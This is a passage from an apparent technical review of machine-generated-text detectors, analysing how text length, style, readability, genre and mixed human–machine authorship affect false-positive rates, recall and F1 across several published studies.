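Giving short texts their own, higher threshold brings false alarms back down, but more machine text then gets through. To catch 80% of machine texts, the threshold has to lie at least 0.84 standard deviations below the machine average μ₁. It also has to lie *z* standard deviations above the human average. Both are possible only if the gap between the two averages is large enough:

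$$\mu_1-\mu_0 \;\ge\; \frac{z\,\sigma_0 + 0.84\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{\rho n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{z\,\sigma_0+0.84\,\sigma_1}{\mu_1-\mu_0}\right)^2$$

Here σ₁ is the standard deviation for single machine tokens. For another recall, another number replaces 0.84.

Janga and Zhan tried the formula on simulated scores with σ₀ = σ₁ = 1, a gap of 0.25 and ρ = 0.54. For 80% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, the required length is 298 tokens. Allowing 5% false positives would reduce that to about 184. Because the formula squares the gap, a detector with half the gap would need four times as much text, or about 1,190 tokens at the 1% rate.

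The simulation also shows that reducing false positives on short texts means missing more machine texts. On 10-token texts, a threshold set for 200-token texts caught 52.5% of machine texts but flagged 29.5% of human ones. A threshold set for 10-token texts held false positives at 1% but caught only 4.3% of machine texts.

### Three detectors on real text

Real scores may not follow these assumptions, so Janga and Zhan also tested Binoculars and the log-likelihood and log-rank scores computed with GPT-2. The human texts were Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews written before instruction-following chatbots existed. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, wrote passages on the same topics. The researchers cut every passage to its first 10 to 200 tokens and set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate.

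| Tokens | Log-likelihood: recall, own threshold | Binoculars: recall, own threshold | Log-likelihood: false positives, 200-token threshold | Binoculars: false positives, 200-token threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 10.5% | 1.0% | 29.4% |
| 20 | 5.1% | 13.0% | 1.3% | 24.0% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 21.6% | 3.5% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 29.3% | 3.4% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 59.1% | 5.8% | 6.8% |

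Log-rank behaved much like log-likelihood. None of the three detectors reached 80% recall at any length. The best result was Binoculars' 59% at 200 tokens (about 140 words), up from 29% at 100 tokens. Some of that increase may come from a larger share of reviews, on which Binoculars did much better than on Wikipedia or news. Reviews made up about half of the 200-token test instead of a third because few news articles were long enough.

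With the threshold set for 200-token texts, Binoculars wrongly flagged 29.4% of 10-token human texts, while log-likelihood flagged fewer than the intended 5% (last two columns). The average Binoculars score for human texts was 0.899 at every length, but shorter texts had more spread-out scores, so more of them crossed the threshold, as in the derivation. The average log-likelihood of human texts fell from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10 (a rise in perplexity from about 32 to 240), which moved it further from the threshold.

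The fall probably occurs because a language model has little context for predicting the first words of a text. Those words make up all of a 10-token excerpt but only a small part of a 200-token one. Binoculars divides by a second measure of unpredictability, which should also be high at the start of a text, so the ratio can stay the same.

Janga and Zhan's full formula includes the moving average, with μ₀(*n*) for the human average at length *n*:

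$$\text{false-positive rate} = 1-\Phi\!\left(z\sqrt{\frac{n}{n_0}} + \frac{\mu_0(n_0)-\mu_0(n)}{\sigma_0/\sqrt{\rho n}}\right)$$

The log-likelihood threshold at 200 tokens was about −2.77. The 10-token human texts averaged −5.48 with a standard deviation of 1.37, so the threshold was almost two standard deviations above their average. This predicts a false-positive rate of about 2.5%, but the team measured 1.0%. The 10-token machine texts averaged −5.35, so by the same calculation only about 1% of them would exceed the threshold. A user would see few false alarms and might not notice that the detector was missing nearly all the machine texts of this length.

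The Kazakh study *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Mansur Ozaman, October 2026) provides a separate check on the simpler formula. It used three pairs of language models to run Binoculars, with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate on full-length human passages. On 50-word excerpts, the false-positive rates were 3.0%, 4.3% and 4.8%. They rose as expected, but the formula would give about 11% when length falls from the median of 175 words to 50. For Binoculars, the formula seems to predict the direction of the error better than its size.

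The minimum-length formula is even less certain in practice. Using log-likelihood scores at 200 tokens, Janga and Zhan estimate that a detector would need about 1,100 tokens to reach 80% recall at a 5% false-positive rate. The same calculation with scores at 10 tokens gives about 6,000. The formula assumes a constant gap between the average human and machine scores, but the gap grew from 0.13 at 10 tokens to 0.46 at 200.

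The spread of human scores also shrank by a factor of 3.3, less than the 4.5 that the square-root rule predicts. Some of the spread probably comes from differences between texts, such as their subject, that more tokens would not average out. The detector might therefore need more than 1,100 tokens to reach 80% recall, or might never reach it. But if the gap kept growing beyond 200 tokens, the detector might need fewer.

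### Trained classifiers can learn that short means machine

A trained classifier doesn't have to average over tokens, so its errors on short text may have a different cause. Ozaman fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on human passages from before ChatGPT and on texts by four generators. At the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier wrongly flagged 7.6% of human passages at full length and 24.4% when it received only the first 50 words.

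The training data may explain the effect of length. The median lengths were similar, at 153 words for machine texts and 175 for human texts, but 18.5% of the machine texts had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human texts. Almost every short text in the training data therefore came from a machine.

Ozaman then added texts by KazLLM and Sherkala, two models adapted to Kazakh. Sherkala's texts are especially short, with 64% under 120 words. The new classifier flagged 82.2% of the 50-word human excerpts as machine-generated. Length may not be the only reason, because the two models also write Kazakh more like people do, which makes human and machine texts harder to separate.

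A classifier trained on other data can make the opposite error. Fakespot and TMR, two of the public English-trained detectors in the study, are versions of RoBERTa. Fakespot flagged 25.5% of full-length Kazakh passages and 87.6% of the 50-word excerpts, while TMR flagged 81.4% of the full passages and 14.2% of the excerpts. No general formula based on length could have predicted both results.

Ozaman tried to correct the problem in training and in the choice of threshold. Its length-matched training shortened half of the human passages to lengths typical of the machine texts, and 15% of the passages in both classes to between 40 and 120 words. This lowered the false positive rate on 50-word excerpts from 26.9% to 13.2% at the default threshold. The starting rate is higher than the 24.4% figure because this version of the classifier had also been trained on Kazakh in the Latin alphabet.

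To set length-specific thresholds, Ozaman cut 391 other human-written passages to 100 or 50 words and found the score that about 1% of them exceeded at each length. The detector then uses a threshold based on the text's length. The table shows the results on 50-word excerpts as Ozaman added changes one at a time.

| Version of mDeBERTa | Human excerpts wrongly flagged | Machine excerpts caught |
|---|---|---|
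| Default threshold of 0.5 | 24.4% | 99.5% |
| Threshold set on full-length human passages | 1.0% | 67.5% |
| Added training in the Latin alphabet | 5.6% | 95.7% |
| Added length-matched training | 3.6% | 94.2% |
| Added length-specific thresholds | 1.3% | 67.3% |

The length-specific thresholds accounted for most of the drop in false positives, but they also lowered recall by 27 percentage points. Without length-matched training, the same kind of threshold gave 1.5% false positives and 79.4% recall. Length-matched training brought false positives to 1.3%, a difference of one text among the 394 human excerpts, so it seems to have lowered recall for no clear benefit once the thresholds were length-specific. The last version did no better on these excerpts than the second, which had neither correction, but its advantage is that it can also handle text in the Latin alphabet.

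Ozaman applied a length-based threshold to every text, so the thresholds also affected generators whose complete texts are short. Recall on complete texts fell only from 99.8% to 98.7% for the four generators in the training data. It fell more for the two Kazakh-adapted models outside the training data, from 48.2% to 45.9% for KazLLM and from 69.3% to 61.3% for Sherkala. These drops amount to two and six texts, respectively, but recall for both models was already low.

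Training on the two models' output was not a reliable fix. With a threshold set on full-length human text, it raised recall to 76.5% for KazLLM and 80.0% for Sherkala. When Ozaman combined this training with Latin-alphabet training, length matching and length-specific thresholds, recall fell to 41.2% for KazLLM, 44.0% for Sherkala and 64.8% for the four original generators.

The released detector instead combines the length-corrected classifier with Binoculars and flags a text if either score is high enough. It caught 57.6% of KazLLM's texts and 65.3% of Sherkala's. Among 50-word excerpts, it caught only 41.1% of the machine-generated ones and wrongly flagged 1.0% of the human ones. Ozaman chose this combination after seeing test results, so these figures may somewhat overstate its accuracy. On separate development data, the detector wrongly flagged 2.3% of the short human excerpts.

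### A threshold for each length

Length-specific thresholds need no assumption about how scores change with length. Janga and Zhan collect *m* human texts of about the same length as the new text and count how many score at least as high:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of human texts scoring at least as high}}{m+1}$$

They flag the new text if *p* is no more than the false-positive rate they want. With 999 human texts and a 5% limit, they flag it if at most 49 of those texts score at least as high. This method, a form of conformal prediction, doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, which fits Binoculars scores poorly. When Janga and Zhan assumed a bell curve to set a 5% threshold, Binoculars flagged only 1.1% to 3.2% of human texts, so it missed machine text that a true 5% threshold would have caught.

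Over 300 random divisions of the data, the average false-positive rate was between 4.9% and 5.0% for every detector at every length, but any single threshold can still give a higher or lower rate. When the log-likelihood threshold was set using 100 human texts of 50 tokens, the actual rate usually fell between 1.9% and 9.8%. With 1,500 texts, it fell between 4.3% and 6.0%. A user therefore needs many human texts at each length.

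A single threshold does not work well across a wide range of lengths. When Janga and Zhan used one Binoculars threshold for texts of 10 to 100 tokens, it wrongly flagged 10.6% of the shortest human texts and 1.4% of the longest. Even at a fixed length, the error rate can vary with the kind of writing. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood threshold wrongly flagged close to 5% of human texts overall, but 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news.

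Using separate thresholds for different text lengths can also increase recall when a detector has to handle texts of many lengths. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced such thresholds in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, before Janga and Zhan. In their data, longer human texts scored higher, so a single threshold high enough for long texts missed short machine texts. On the MAGE benchmark at a 1% false-positive rate, Binoculars caught 75.8% of machine texts with separate thresholds and 50.2% with a single one. Janga and Zhan's Binoculars scores instead required a higher threshold for short texts, so users have to measure which way to adjust the threshold.

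### Refusing to judge

A detector's verdict can be uninformative even when its false-positive rate is correct. If 2% of texts are machine-generated, a flag from Binoculars at 10 tokens, where its recall is 10.5% and its false-positive rate is 5%, raises the chance of machine authorship to only 4%. At 200 tokens, a flag raises it to 19%. A flag from log-likelihood at 10 tokens is no evidence of machine authorship, because the detector flagged a smaller share of machine texts than of human texts. The absence of a flag is equally uninformative at that length.

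Janga and Zhan therefore let the user set a minimum recall, and have the detector return "insufficient evidence" for texts of a given length if the whole confidence interval for its measured recall at that length is below the minimum. With a minimum of 80%, none of the three detectors would classify any text in the test. With 50%, only Binoculars would, and only at 200 tokens. With 30%, all three would classify 200-token texts.

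This rule is weak because it averages recall over generators. Log-likelihood passed the 30% minimum at 200 tokens because it caught 61% of Llama's texts, but it caught only 11.5% of Mistral's. A user who doesn't know which model people are using can't be sure that the measured recall applies. Refusing to judge very short texts is still better than setting a new threshold, which can only exchange one kind of error for the other.

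Commercial detectors already refuse short texts, though they use a fixed word count:

- Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to schools and universities, raised its minimum from 150 to 300 words soon after launch because longer submissions gave more accurate results, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Turnitin's *File requirements for an AI writing report* specifies 300 words of prose.
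- Pangram (2025) required at least 50 words, explaining that a word such as "delve" proves nothing without its context. The minimum was 75 words for the version that Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.1*, describe.
- The detector Originality.ai requires 100 words on its website. Its help page *Minimum Word Counts For Scans* sets no minimum for customers who connect their own software, but warns that accuracy falls below 100 words.

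### Detectors that do better on short text

Janga and Zhan tested three simple scores on text from two small generators, but no trained classifiers. Trained detectors can extract more information from each token. *SPADE*, for example, trains two artificial prompts, one for human text and one for machine text, and checks which makes a language model assign the text a higher probability. On creative writing cut to 75 tokens, it had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.787 for both Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT.

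SPADE also adds up evidence token by token, so the square-root rule should still apply to it. It probably needs less text because its training widens the gap between human and machine scores. But the comparison exaggerates SPADE's lead, because all the detectors used Qwen3, a language model with which Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did much worse than with Llama 3.1.

*READER* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model trained to write out its reasons before giving a verdict. It was more than 90% accurate on passages under 150 tokens and close to 100% on longer ones. The model returns a label, so there is no numerical threshold to adjust for length. But the test passages came from the same collection as the training texts. Su and colleagues also compared different passages at each length instead of shortening the same ones, so some of the difference in accuracy could come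 from the kind of writing.

Training does not fully remove the disadvantage of short text. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* found that BERT classifiers did better on longer excerpts, even with a separate classifier trained for each length so that shortness could not serve as a sign of machine text. Commercial detectors may need less text than any of these, since Jabarian and Imas report error rates near zero for Pangram even on passages of 50 words or fewer.

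## How do wording, sentence length and reading difficulty change the F1?

Texts of the same length can differ in vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation, and detectors respond to all of these. In *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* (2024), Doughman, Afzal and colleagues grouped test texts by such properties and calculated the F1 for each group. It fell to zero in some groups. These results are hard to interpret because a group's F1 also depends on how many of its texts are machine-generated.

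### The detectors and their scores across datasets

Doughman and colleagues used three datasets. They took English texts, including scientific abstracts, from M4. OUTFOX pairs student essays with machine-generated essays on the same assignments. IDMGSP contains human-written and machine-generated scientific papers, but they used only the abstracts because these are similar in length.

Their main detector, LR-GLTR, is a logistic regression on 14 numbers. Four count the words in each of GLTR's rank bands, and the other ten describe how probable the words were compared with a language model's most likely word at each point. They also tested RoBERTa fine-tuned on M4, OpenAI's RoBERTa detector for GPT-2, Binoculars, and Llama-3.1-8B, which they just prompted to classify the text.

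| Detector | Training texts | Test texts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR-GLTR | M4 abstracts | M4 abstracts, ChatGPT | 0.95 |
| LR-GLTR | M4 abstracts | M4 abstracts, Cohere | 0.92 |
| LR-GLTR | M4 abstracts | M4 abstracts, GPT-3.5 | 0.79 |
| LR-GLTR | M4 abstracts | OUTFOX essays | 0.60 |
| LR-GLTR | M4 abstracts | IDMGSP abstracts | 0.53 |
| LR-GLTR | OUTFOX essays | OUTFOX essays | 0.91 |
| LR-GLTR | OUTFOX essays | IDMGSP abstracts | 0.53 |
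| RoBERTa | M4 abstracts | M4 abstracts, ChatGPT | 0.99 |
| RoBERTa | M4 abstracts | IDMGSP abstracts | 0.33 |
| OpenAI's detector | GPT-2 output | GPT-2 output | 0.95 |
| OpenAI's detector | GPT-2 output | IDMGSP abstracts | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | IDMGSP abstracts | 0.50 |

If half the test texts are human, labelling them at random gives a macro-F1 of about 0.50, and giving them all the same label yields 0.33. RoBERTa scored 0.33 on the IDMGSP abstracts, so it probably put nearly all of them in one class. It had also been trained on scientific abstracts, so the genre had hardly changed.

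To find the cause, Doughman and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates how much each part of a text contributes to the detector's score by comparing the score with and without that part. Punctuation marks and spaces were among the largest contributors, so formatting differences between the two datasets may have caused the failure.

Detectors can score highly without formatting traces, and these traces are not the only reason detectors fail on other kinds of text. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) standardised the punctuation and spacing of their human texts and removed headings, bullet points and stock openings such as "Certainly!" from the machine texts. They then fine-tuned a multilingual RoBERTa and a small DeBERTa. Accuracy was still nearly perfect on text like their training data, but it fell as low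 as 57% when detectors trained on scientific abstracts had to classify news.

### F1 by adverbs, sentence length and reading ease

Doughman and colleagues used a program to tag each word's part of speech and to find named entities, such as people, places and organisations. They divided the counts of adverbs, nouns, verbs, grammatical objects and named entities by the number of tokens. They also measured average sentence length and counted the words that appear exactly once or exactly twice in a text.

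For reading difficulty they used the Flesch Reading Ease score. *DetectRL-X* (2026), a multilingual detection benchmark, gives the formula:

$$\text{Flesch} = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher reading-ease scores mean easier text. A text with 12 words per sentence and 1.3 syllables per word scores 85, and one with 25 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores 29. Shuffling the words within each sentence would leave the score unchanged. Because the formula includes sentence length, the sentence-length and reading-ease groups overlap, and their results are not independent evidence.

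The main findings concern LR-GLTR:

- On IDMGSP abstracts, F1 fell for both classes as the share of adverbs rose. The paper's introduction gives falls from 0.4 to 0 for human texts and from 0.6 to 0.3 for machine texts, while its analysis describes both scores as dropping to near zero.
- On the same abstracts, longer sentences, more named entities and more objects brought the human-class F1 down to zero, while the machine-class F1 became nearly perfect. Doughman and colleagues conclude that the detector can no longer recognise human writing of this kind.
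- On OUTFOX essays, the detector made few errors on the most difficult texts and missed more machine essays as the writing became easier. It had trouble with human essays at every level of difficulty.
- On M4 abstracts by GPT-3.5, it did best when few words occurred only once and many occurred twice, and worse when the vocabulary was more varied. Longer texts naturally contain more words that occur once, so these groups may also differ in length.

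The detector's overall macro-F1 on IDMGSP was 0.53, close to chance, so the first two findings show how errors are distributed when detection has failed. On the GPT-3.5 abstracts, which resembled its training data, the detector's F1 stayed above 0.5 in every part-of-speech group.

The evidence on named entities is weaker still for Llama-3.1-8B. The abstracts it misclassified contained a slightly smaller share of named entities than those it classified correctly (p = 0.022), but named entities were one of several properties tested, and the model's macro-F1 was only 0.50.

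### How the share of machine texts changes a group's F1

Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine texts and wrongly flags 20% of human texts, whatever their style. The columns below show four groups that differ only in their share of machine texts.

| | 20% machine | 50% machine | 80% machine | 100% machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| F1, machine class | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
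| F1, human class | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

In the audit, only machine-generated texts had a noun ratio above 0.58. The human-class F1 for that group is zero because it contains no human texts to recognise.

Other groups probably had unequal shares of human and machine text too, because the two differ in the properties that define the groups. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues found that machine texts were harder to read than human texts in all three collections they measured. Groups of difficult texts from these collections would therefore contain more machine text. But in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026), a study of emotional writing, the machine texts were easier to read, with Flesch scores of 88 for GPT-4o and 92 for DeepSeek, compared with 72 for human texts. Grouping texts by vocabulary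 has the same problem, since nearly all the studies reviewed in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) found less varied vocabulary in machine text.

Adding machine texts to a group raises the machine-class F1 and lowers the human-class F1 if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. The results for sentence length, named entities and objects moved in these opposite directions, so the mix of human and machine texts could explain much of them. The mix must have been very uneven. A human-class F1 of zero means that the detector labelled every human text in the group as machine-generated, or that the group had no human texts. In that case, the machine-class F1 could be at most 0.67 in an evenly divided group, and could reach 0.95 only if at least 90% of the texts were machine-generated. LR-GLTR may well misclassify human texts with long sentences, but the evidence comes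 from the few human texts in groups that were almost entirely machine-generated.

The adverb result is more reliable. Both F1 scores fell, which a change in the mix of human and machine texts can't cause by itself, so the detector did worse on those texts unless the groups were too small to tell. With the same caveat, Binoculars did worse as sentences became longer, and its F1 dropped from about 0.9 to about 0.3 for both classes. With both scores at 0.3, it classifies only about 30% of the texts correctly, which is worse than guessing.

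The mix of texts can reverse a ranking. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) extended MAGE to 30 generators in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*. They trained one classifier on all the texts and a separate one for each of the 300 combinations of text source and generator.

| | One general classifier | Average of 300 specialised classifiers |
|---|---|---|
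| Average recall of the two classes | 0.838 | 0.954 |
| AUROC | 0.969 | 0.989 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.832 | 0.787 |

The specialised classifiers were better at recognising both classes together, but their macro-F1 was lower. The imbalance between human and machine texts seems enough to explain the lower score. The average source has about 2,900 human test texts but only about 100 from each generator. If each test used all the human texts from its source, labelling 95.4% of each class correctly would give a macro-F1 of 0.78. El Attar and colleagues instead take the lower score as a sign that results vary between combinations.

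### What a sound comparison would report

To compare groups fairly, researchers should report each group's recall and false-positive rate at the same threshold, along with its numbers of human and machine texts. Janga and Zhan report both rates by length. The numbers of texts matter because one error in a group with 20 human texts changes the false-positive rate by five percentage points. To compare groups with a single F1, researchers can weight the texts so that every group has the same share of machine text.

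Even these rates would not show which property caused a difference, because texts with long sentences may also differ in subject, author or formatting. A stronger test changes the wording of a text and keeps everything else the same. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) came close to this in *Style as a Confound*. They ran 13 openly available detectors on 135,389 documents from a professional editing service, mostly academic and application writing, before and after a human editor revised each document's English.

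The same kind of editing made one detector flag fewer documents and another flag more. On documents from before ChatGPT, the classifier trained on MAGE flagged 16.7% of the originals and 7.6% of the edited versions, while Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2% and 31.6%. Another table in the paper gives somewhat different changes for the same period, but in the same directions. Wording can therefore change a verdict when the author and content stay the same, but polished English doesn't consistently look more or less machine-generated.

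The experiment provides less evidence about sentence length. In a sample of 6,000 pairs, editing shortened the average sentence only from 24.4 to 23.5 words and barely changed the reading level. The correlation between changes in sentence length and changes in score was between −0.04 and 0.02, but such small edits can't show how scores differ when one text's sentences are twice as long as another's. Park and colleagues also had no machine-generated texts, so they could measure false positives but not recall.

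### Features that point in different directions

Pudasaini and colleagues built detectors from measurable properties of the text. They began with 38 properties, covering length, vocabulary, readability, grammar and style, and repeatedly removed the least useful until 30 remained. On PAN CLEF, a collection of essays, news and fiction, their best detector had an F1 of 97.3%. It caught 98.0% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 6.0% of human ones.

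On COLING, a more varied collection, the best F1 was 80.3%. In an error analysis of 10,000 texts, the classifier wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts (74%) as machine-generated. Its machine-class F1 was still 0.81 because it correctly flagged 98% of the machine texts, which made up 63% of the sample. Labeling every text in the sample as machine-generated would give a machine-class F1 of 0.77. The classifier's human-class F1 was 0.40.

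Several features were also higher in human texts in some collections and higher in machine texts in others. Each cell below gives the average for human texts, then for machine texts. Ghostbuster, the third collection, contains essays, news and creative writing.

| Feature | PAN CLEF | COLING | Ghostbuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.56, 0.59 | 0.63, 0.61 | 0.49, 0.49 |
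| Discourse markers per text | 0.66, 0.51 | 0.38, 0.55 | 2.13, 1.38 |
| Modal verbs per 100 words | 1.5, 0.9 | 1.2, 1.4 | 1.2, 1.1 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 64, 43 | 78, 72 | 82, 70 |
| Variation in sentence length, in words | 14.7, 8.6 | 8.9, 7.9 | 7.6, 6.1 |

A classifier trained on PAN CLEF could learn that modal verbs such as "might" suggest a human author, which would mislead it on COLING. Human and machine texts differed in the same direction on reading ease and variation in sentence length in all three collections, but a threshold that works well for one collection would not suit another. A Flesch score of 65 is typical of human text in PAN CLEF, while in Ghostbuster even the machine texts average 70.

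The PAN CLEF classifiers relied most on variety in parts of speech, while the COLING classifiers relied most on the number of paragraphs and how much a compression program could shrink the text. When the PAN CLEF classifiers labeled COLING texts, their F1 fell to between 67% and 77%, no better than always answering "machine" if the share of machine texts matched the sample's.

Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned to recognise particular datasets. An inconsistent measurement may also have contributed to the classifiers' failure. They define variety in parts of speech as an entropy, which can't exceed about 5.6 even with 50 different tags. Its average is about 2.3 in PAN CLEF, but 12.0 in COLING and about 13 in Ghostbuster. The last two values look more like counts of distinct tags. If the classifiers received these values, part of their failure came from the calculation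 rather than the writing.

The misclassified COLING texts were also shorter, but the difference is smaller in the medians than in the averages. The wrongly flagged human texts had a median of 171 words, compared with 212 for those labelled correctly, so a few very long texts account for much of the gap between the averages. For machine texts, the median was 183 words for those missed and 198 for those caught. Very short texts were a particular source of error. The most common length was 34 words among the wrongly flagged human texts and 14 among the missed machine texts.

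### Vocabulary and readability as clues

El Attar and colleagues tested which properties matter by removing groups of features and retraining their classifier. With all 284 features, the classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.832 on familiar text. Removing three measures of vocabulary lowered this to 0.689, while removing the two readability measures changed it by 0.001. On new text sources with GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol as generators, the score fell from 0.811 to 0.575 without the vocabulary measures and to 0.810 without the readability measures. With only the three vocabulary measures, the classifier scored 0.894.

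Readability may still matter more than this suggests, because the classifier kept its counts of words, sentences and long words, from which it could recover much of the same information. One of the vocabulary measures also counts words that occur nowhere else in the test set, so nobody could calculate it for a single text. But the importance of vocabulary fits the earlier audit, since a detector that treats limited vocabulary as a sign of machine text will tend to miss machine texts with varied vocabulary.

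Xia and colleagues looked for features that predict when a detector will fail. For each of 80 features, they measured how much the gap between human and machine texts changed from the training data to the test data, and correlated this change with accuracy. The strongest overall correlation was 0.42, for past-tense verbs when the generator changed. When the dataset changed, no correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of features tested.

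The method could have missed important features, however, because it treats an increase and a decrease in the gap as opposites. If both hurt accuracy equally, they cancel out and the correlation is close to zero. The result therefore doesn't rule out that a change in reading difficulty makes detectors fail.

### Newer detectors and generators

The effect sizes in the 2024 audit do not apply to the strongest current detectors. Desai and colleagues ran Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 9,687 English human texts. Pangram flagged none as machine-generated and Gemini flagged one, and both caught about 97% of fully machine-generated texts. With so few false positives, grouping these human texts by adverb use or sentence length would reveal almost nothing.

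Many open detectors make enough errors for wording to affect their results. At the thresholds used in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Binoculars and an open version of Pangram each missed more than a quarter of the fully machine-generated English texts in RAID. Unusual wording can also cause a commercial detector to miss machine-generated text. *SnapJudge* (2026), which tests detectors on mathematical writing, reports that Pangram 4 detected only 32% of machine-written proofs when given text extracted from PDF files.

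The generators' style has changed as well. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) compared text from nine recent models with human writing. All nine models used rare word combinations more often, and more often made a thing the subject of a verb that normally takes a person or animal, as when a computer function "swallows" an error. Most also placed related words further apart. These habits make text harder to process, but none of them enters the Flesch formula directly, so an audit that groups texts by Flesch score could miss the change. The habits can also weaken between versions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of such features.

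## How do lists, genre and mixed authorship change detection?

Two texts with similar wording can differ in layout, in the order of their ideas and in who wrote which part. Kushnareva, Gaintseva and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on all three together in *AI-generated text boundary detection with RoFT*. They used the students' boundary game, in which a language model may take over partway through a passage, but gave the detectors all ten sentences at once.

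The topics were news, presidential speeches, short stories and recipes. The team took 8,943 passages from the game, most of which were continued by versions of GPT-2, and made 6,940 more by having ChatGPT continue the same human openings.

### Finding the boundary by machine

The team compared three main kinds of detector:

- They fine-tuned RoBERTa to choose among ten answers, one for each possible position of the boundary.
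- The perplexity detectors measure the average and the spread of the token log-probabilities in each sentence. A simple classifier then looks for the boundary in those numbers.
- The topological detectors treat RoBERTa's token vectors as points in space and estimate their intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the points spread out. A crumpled sheet of paper fills three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of two. The detectors compute this for a window that slides along the text and look for a change.

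The next table shows how often each detector found the boundary in the ChatGPT passages.

| Detector | Exact sentence | Within one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, better of two versions | 55% | 79% |
| Perplexity under Phi-1.5 | 51% | 74% |
| Perplexity under GPT-2 | 35% | 60% |
| Sentence lengths only | 26% | 46% |
| Topological, 20-token window | 20% | 35% |
| Topological, 100-token window | 17% | 36% |
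| Always the most common answer | 14% | 24% |
| GPT-4, simply asked | 9% | 25% |

Phi-1.5 is a small model, but its training data included text by GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. It did better than Llama-2-7B, which found 42% of the boundaries despite being about five times as large. For a perplexity detector, training on text in the generator's style seems to matter more than model size.

The human part of these passages usually had a lower intrinsic dimension than the machine part. Earlier work had found the opposite, and the results may differ because these passages are so short.

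### New topics and generators

The team then trained each detector on three topics and tested it on the fourth. Each cell gives the accuracy on new passages about the three training topics, followed by the accuracy on the fourth.

| Topic left out | RoBERTa | Perplexity under Phi-1.5 | Topological, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential speeches | 57%, 31% | 53%, 52% | 20%, 14% |
| News | 53%, 38% | 53%, 46% | 21%, 17% |
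| Short stories | 54%, 29% | 49%, 56% | 21%, 18% |
| Recipes | 43%, 13% | 60%, 24% | 19%, 20% |

On recipes, RoBERTa did no better than a program that always gives the most common answer. RoBERTa's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) grew from 1.6 sentences on familiar topics to 4.3 on recipes. It tended to label whole recipes as machine-generated, although every passage opens with a human-written sentence. The topological detector's accuracy did not drop on recipes, but it was already low.

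Kushnareva and colleagues attribute the failure to the structure of recipes, which often contain numbered lists and begin with a very long sentence. In one of their examples, the first "sentence" is the title of a pasta bake followed by all 14 ingredients. This explanation is plausible, but they did not retest without the lists. Recipes also consist mostly of short commands, which are rare in news, speeches and stories, so the lists may not be the main cause.

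When RoBERTa misplaced the boundary in recipes, it put it too early. The team found that using the later of the boundaries predicted by RoBERTa and perplexity improved accuracy on new topics by about 3% over the best single detector.

Unfamiliar generators caused even larger differences. RoBERTa found about 60% of the boundaries for CTRL, an early model that users steer with topic codes, but 20% for GPT-3 and 9% for the smallest GPT-2. It found 6% when the passage switched to an unrelated news article instead of a machine continuation. Detectors can therefore fail on text that is either much worse or much better than their training examples. The team suggests that RoBERTa had learned to treat irregular writing as human, since the first-person stories in its training data are also irregular. But the boundaries in GPT-2's passages were also in different positions from those in the other generators'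 passages, and that alone would cause a classifier to fail if it had learned where boundaries usually occur.

### When a turn in the story looks like a change of author

Perplexity usually drops where the machine text begins, and the simplest perplexity classifier learned to detect this drop. A change of subject can also cause a drop. For example, when a story takes an unexpected turn, the sentence with the turn is hard to predict, and the sentences that follow from it are easier.

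One of the printed stories shows how this can mislead a detector:

1. A person wrote only the first sentence, in which a father tells his son that his parents love him.
2. ChatGPT wrote the son's reply, which takes up the second and third sentences.
3. The fourth sentence leaves the dialogue for the past and mentions how long it had been since they last said such things.
4. The fifth explains that their relationship "had been strained for years".

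The machine text starts at the second sentence, but the perplexity detector placed the boundary at the fifth, probably because the fourth sentence was surprising and the fifth followed naturally from it. If so, the detector picked up a real change in the story and misclassified it as a change of author.

Human-written stories contain such changes too. When the team plotted perplexity sentence by sentence, human text typically had two or three peaks, often with one in the middle. RoBERTa often placed the boundary at the fifth or sixth sentence of stories written entirely by people, and the team concludes that it misclassified plot turns as machine text.

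RoBERTa doesn't receive perplexity scores, so the conclusion is based on the peaks and errors occurring in the same place. The detector that does receive them found 56% of the boundaries in unfamiliar stories, compared with RoBERTa's 29%, even though the peaks should have misled it more. Kushnareva and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the log-probabilities within each sentence, which gives the detector a second way to distinguish the two kinds of drop.

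### Genre when the detector has seen it before

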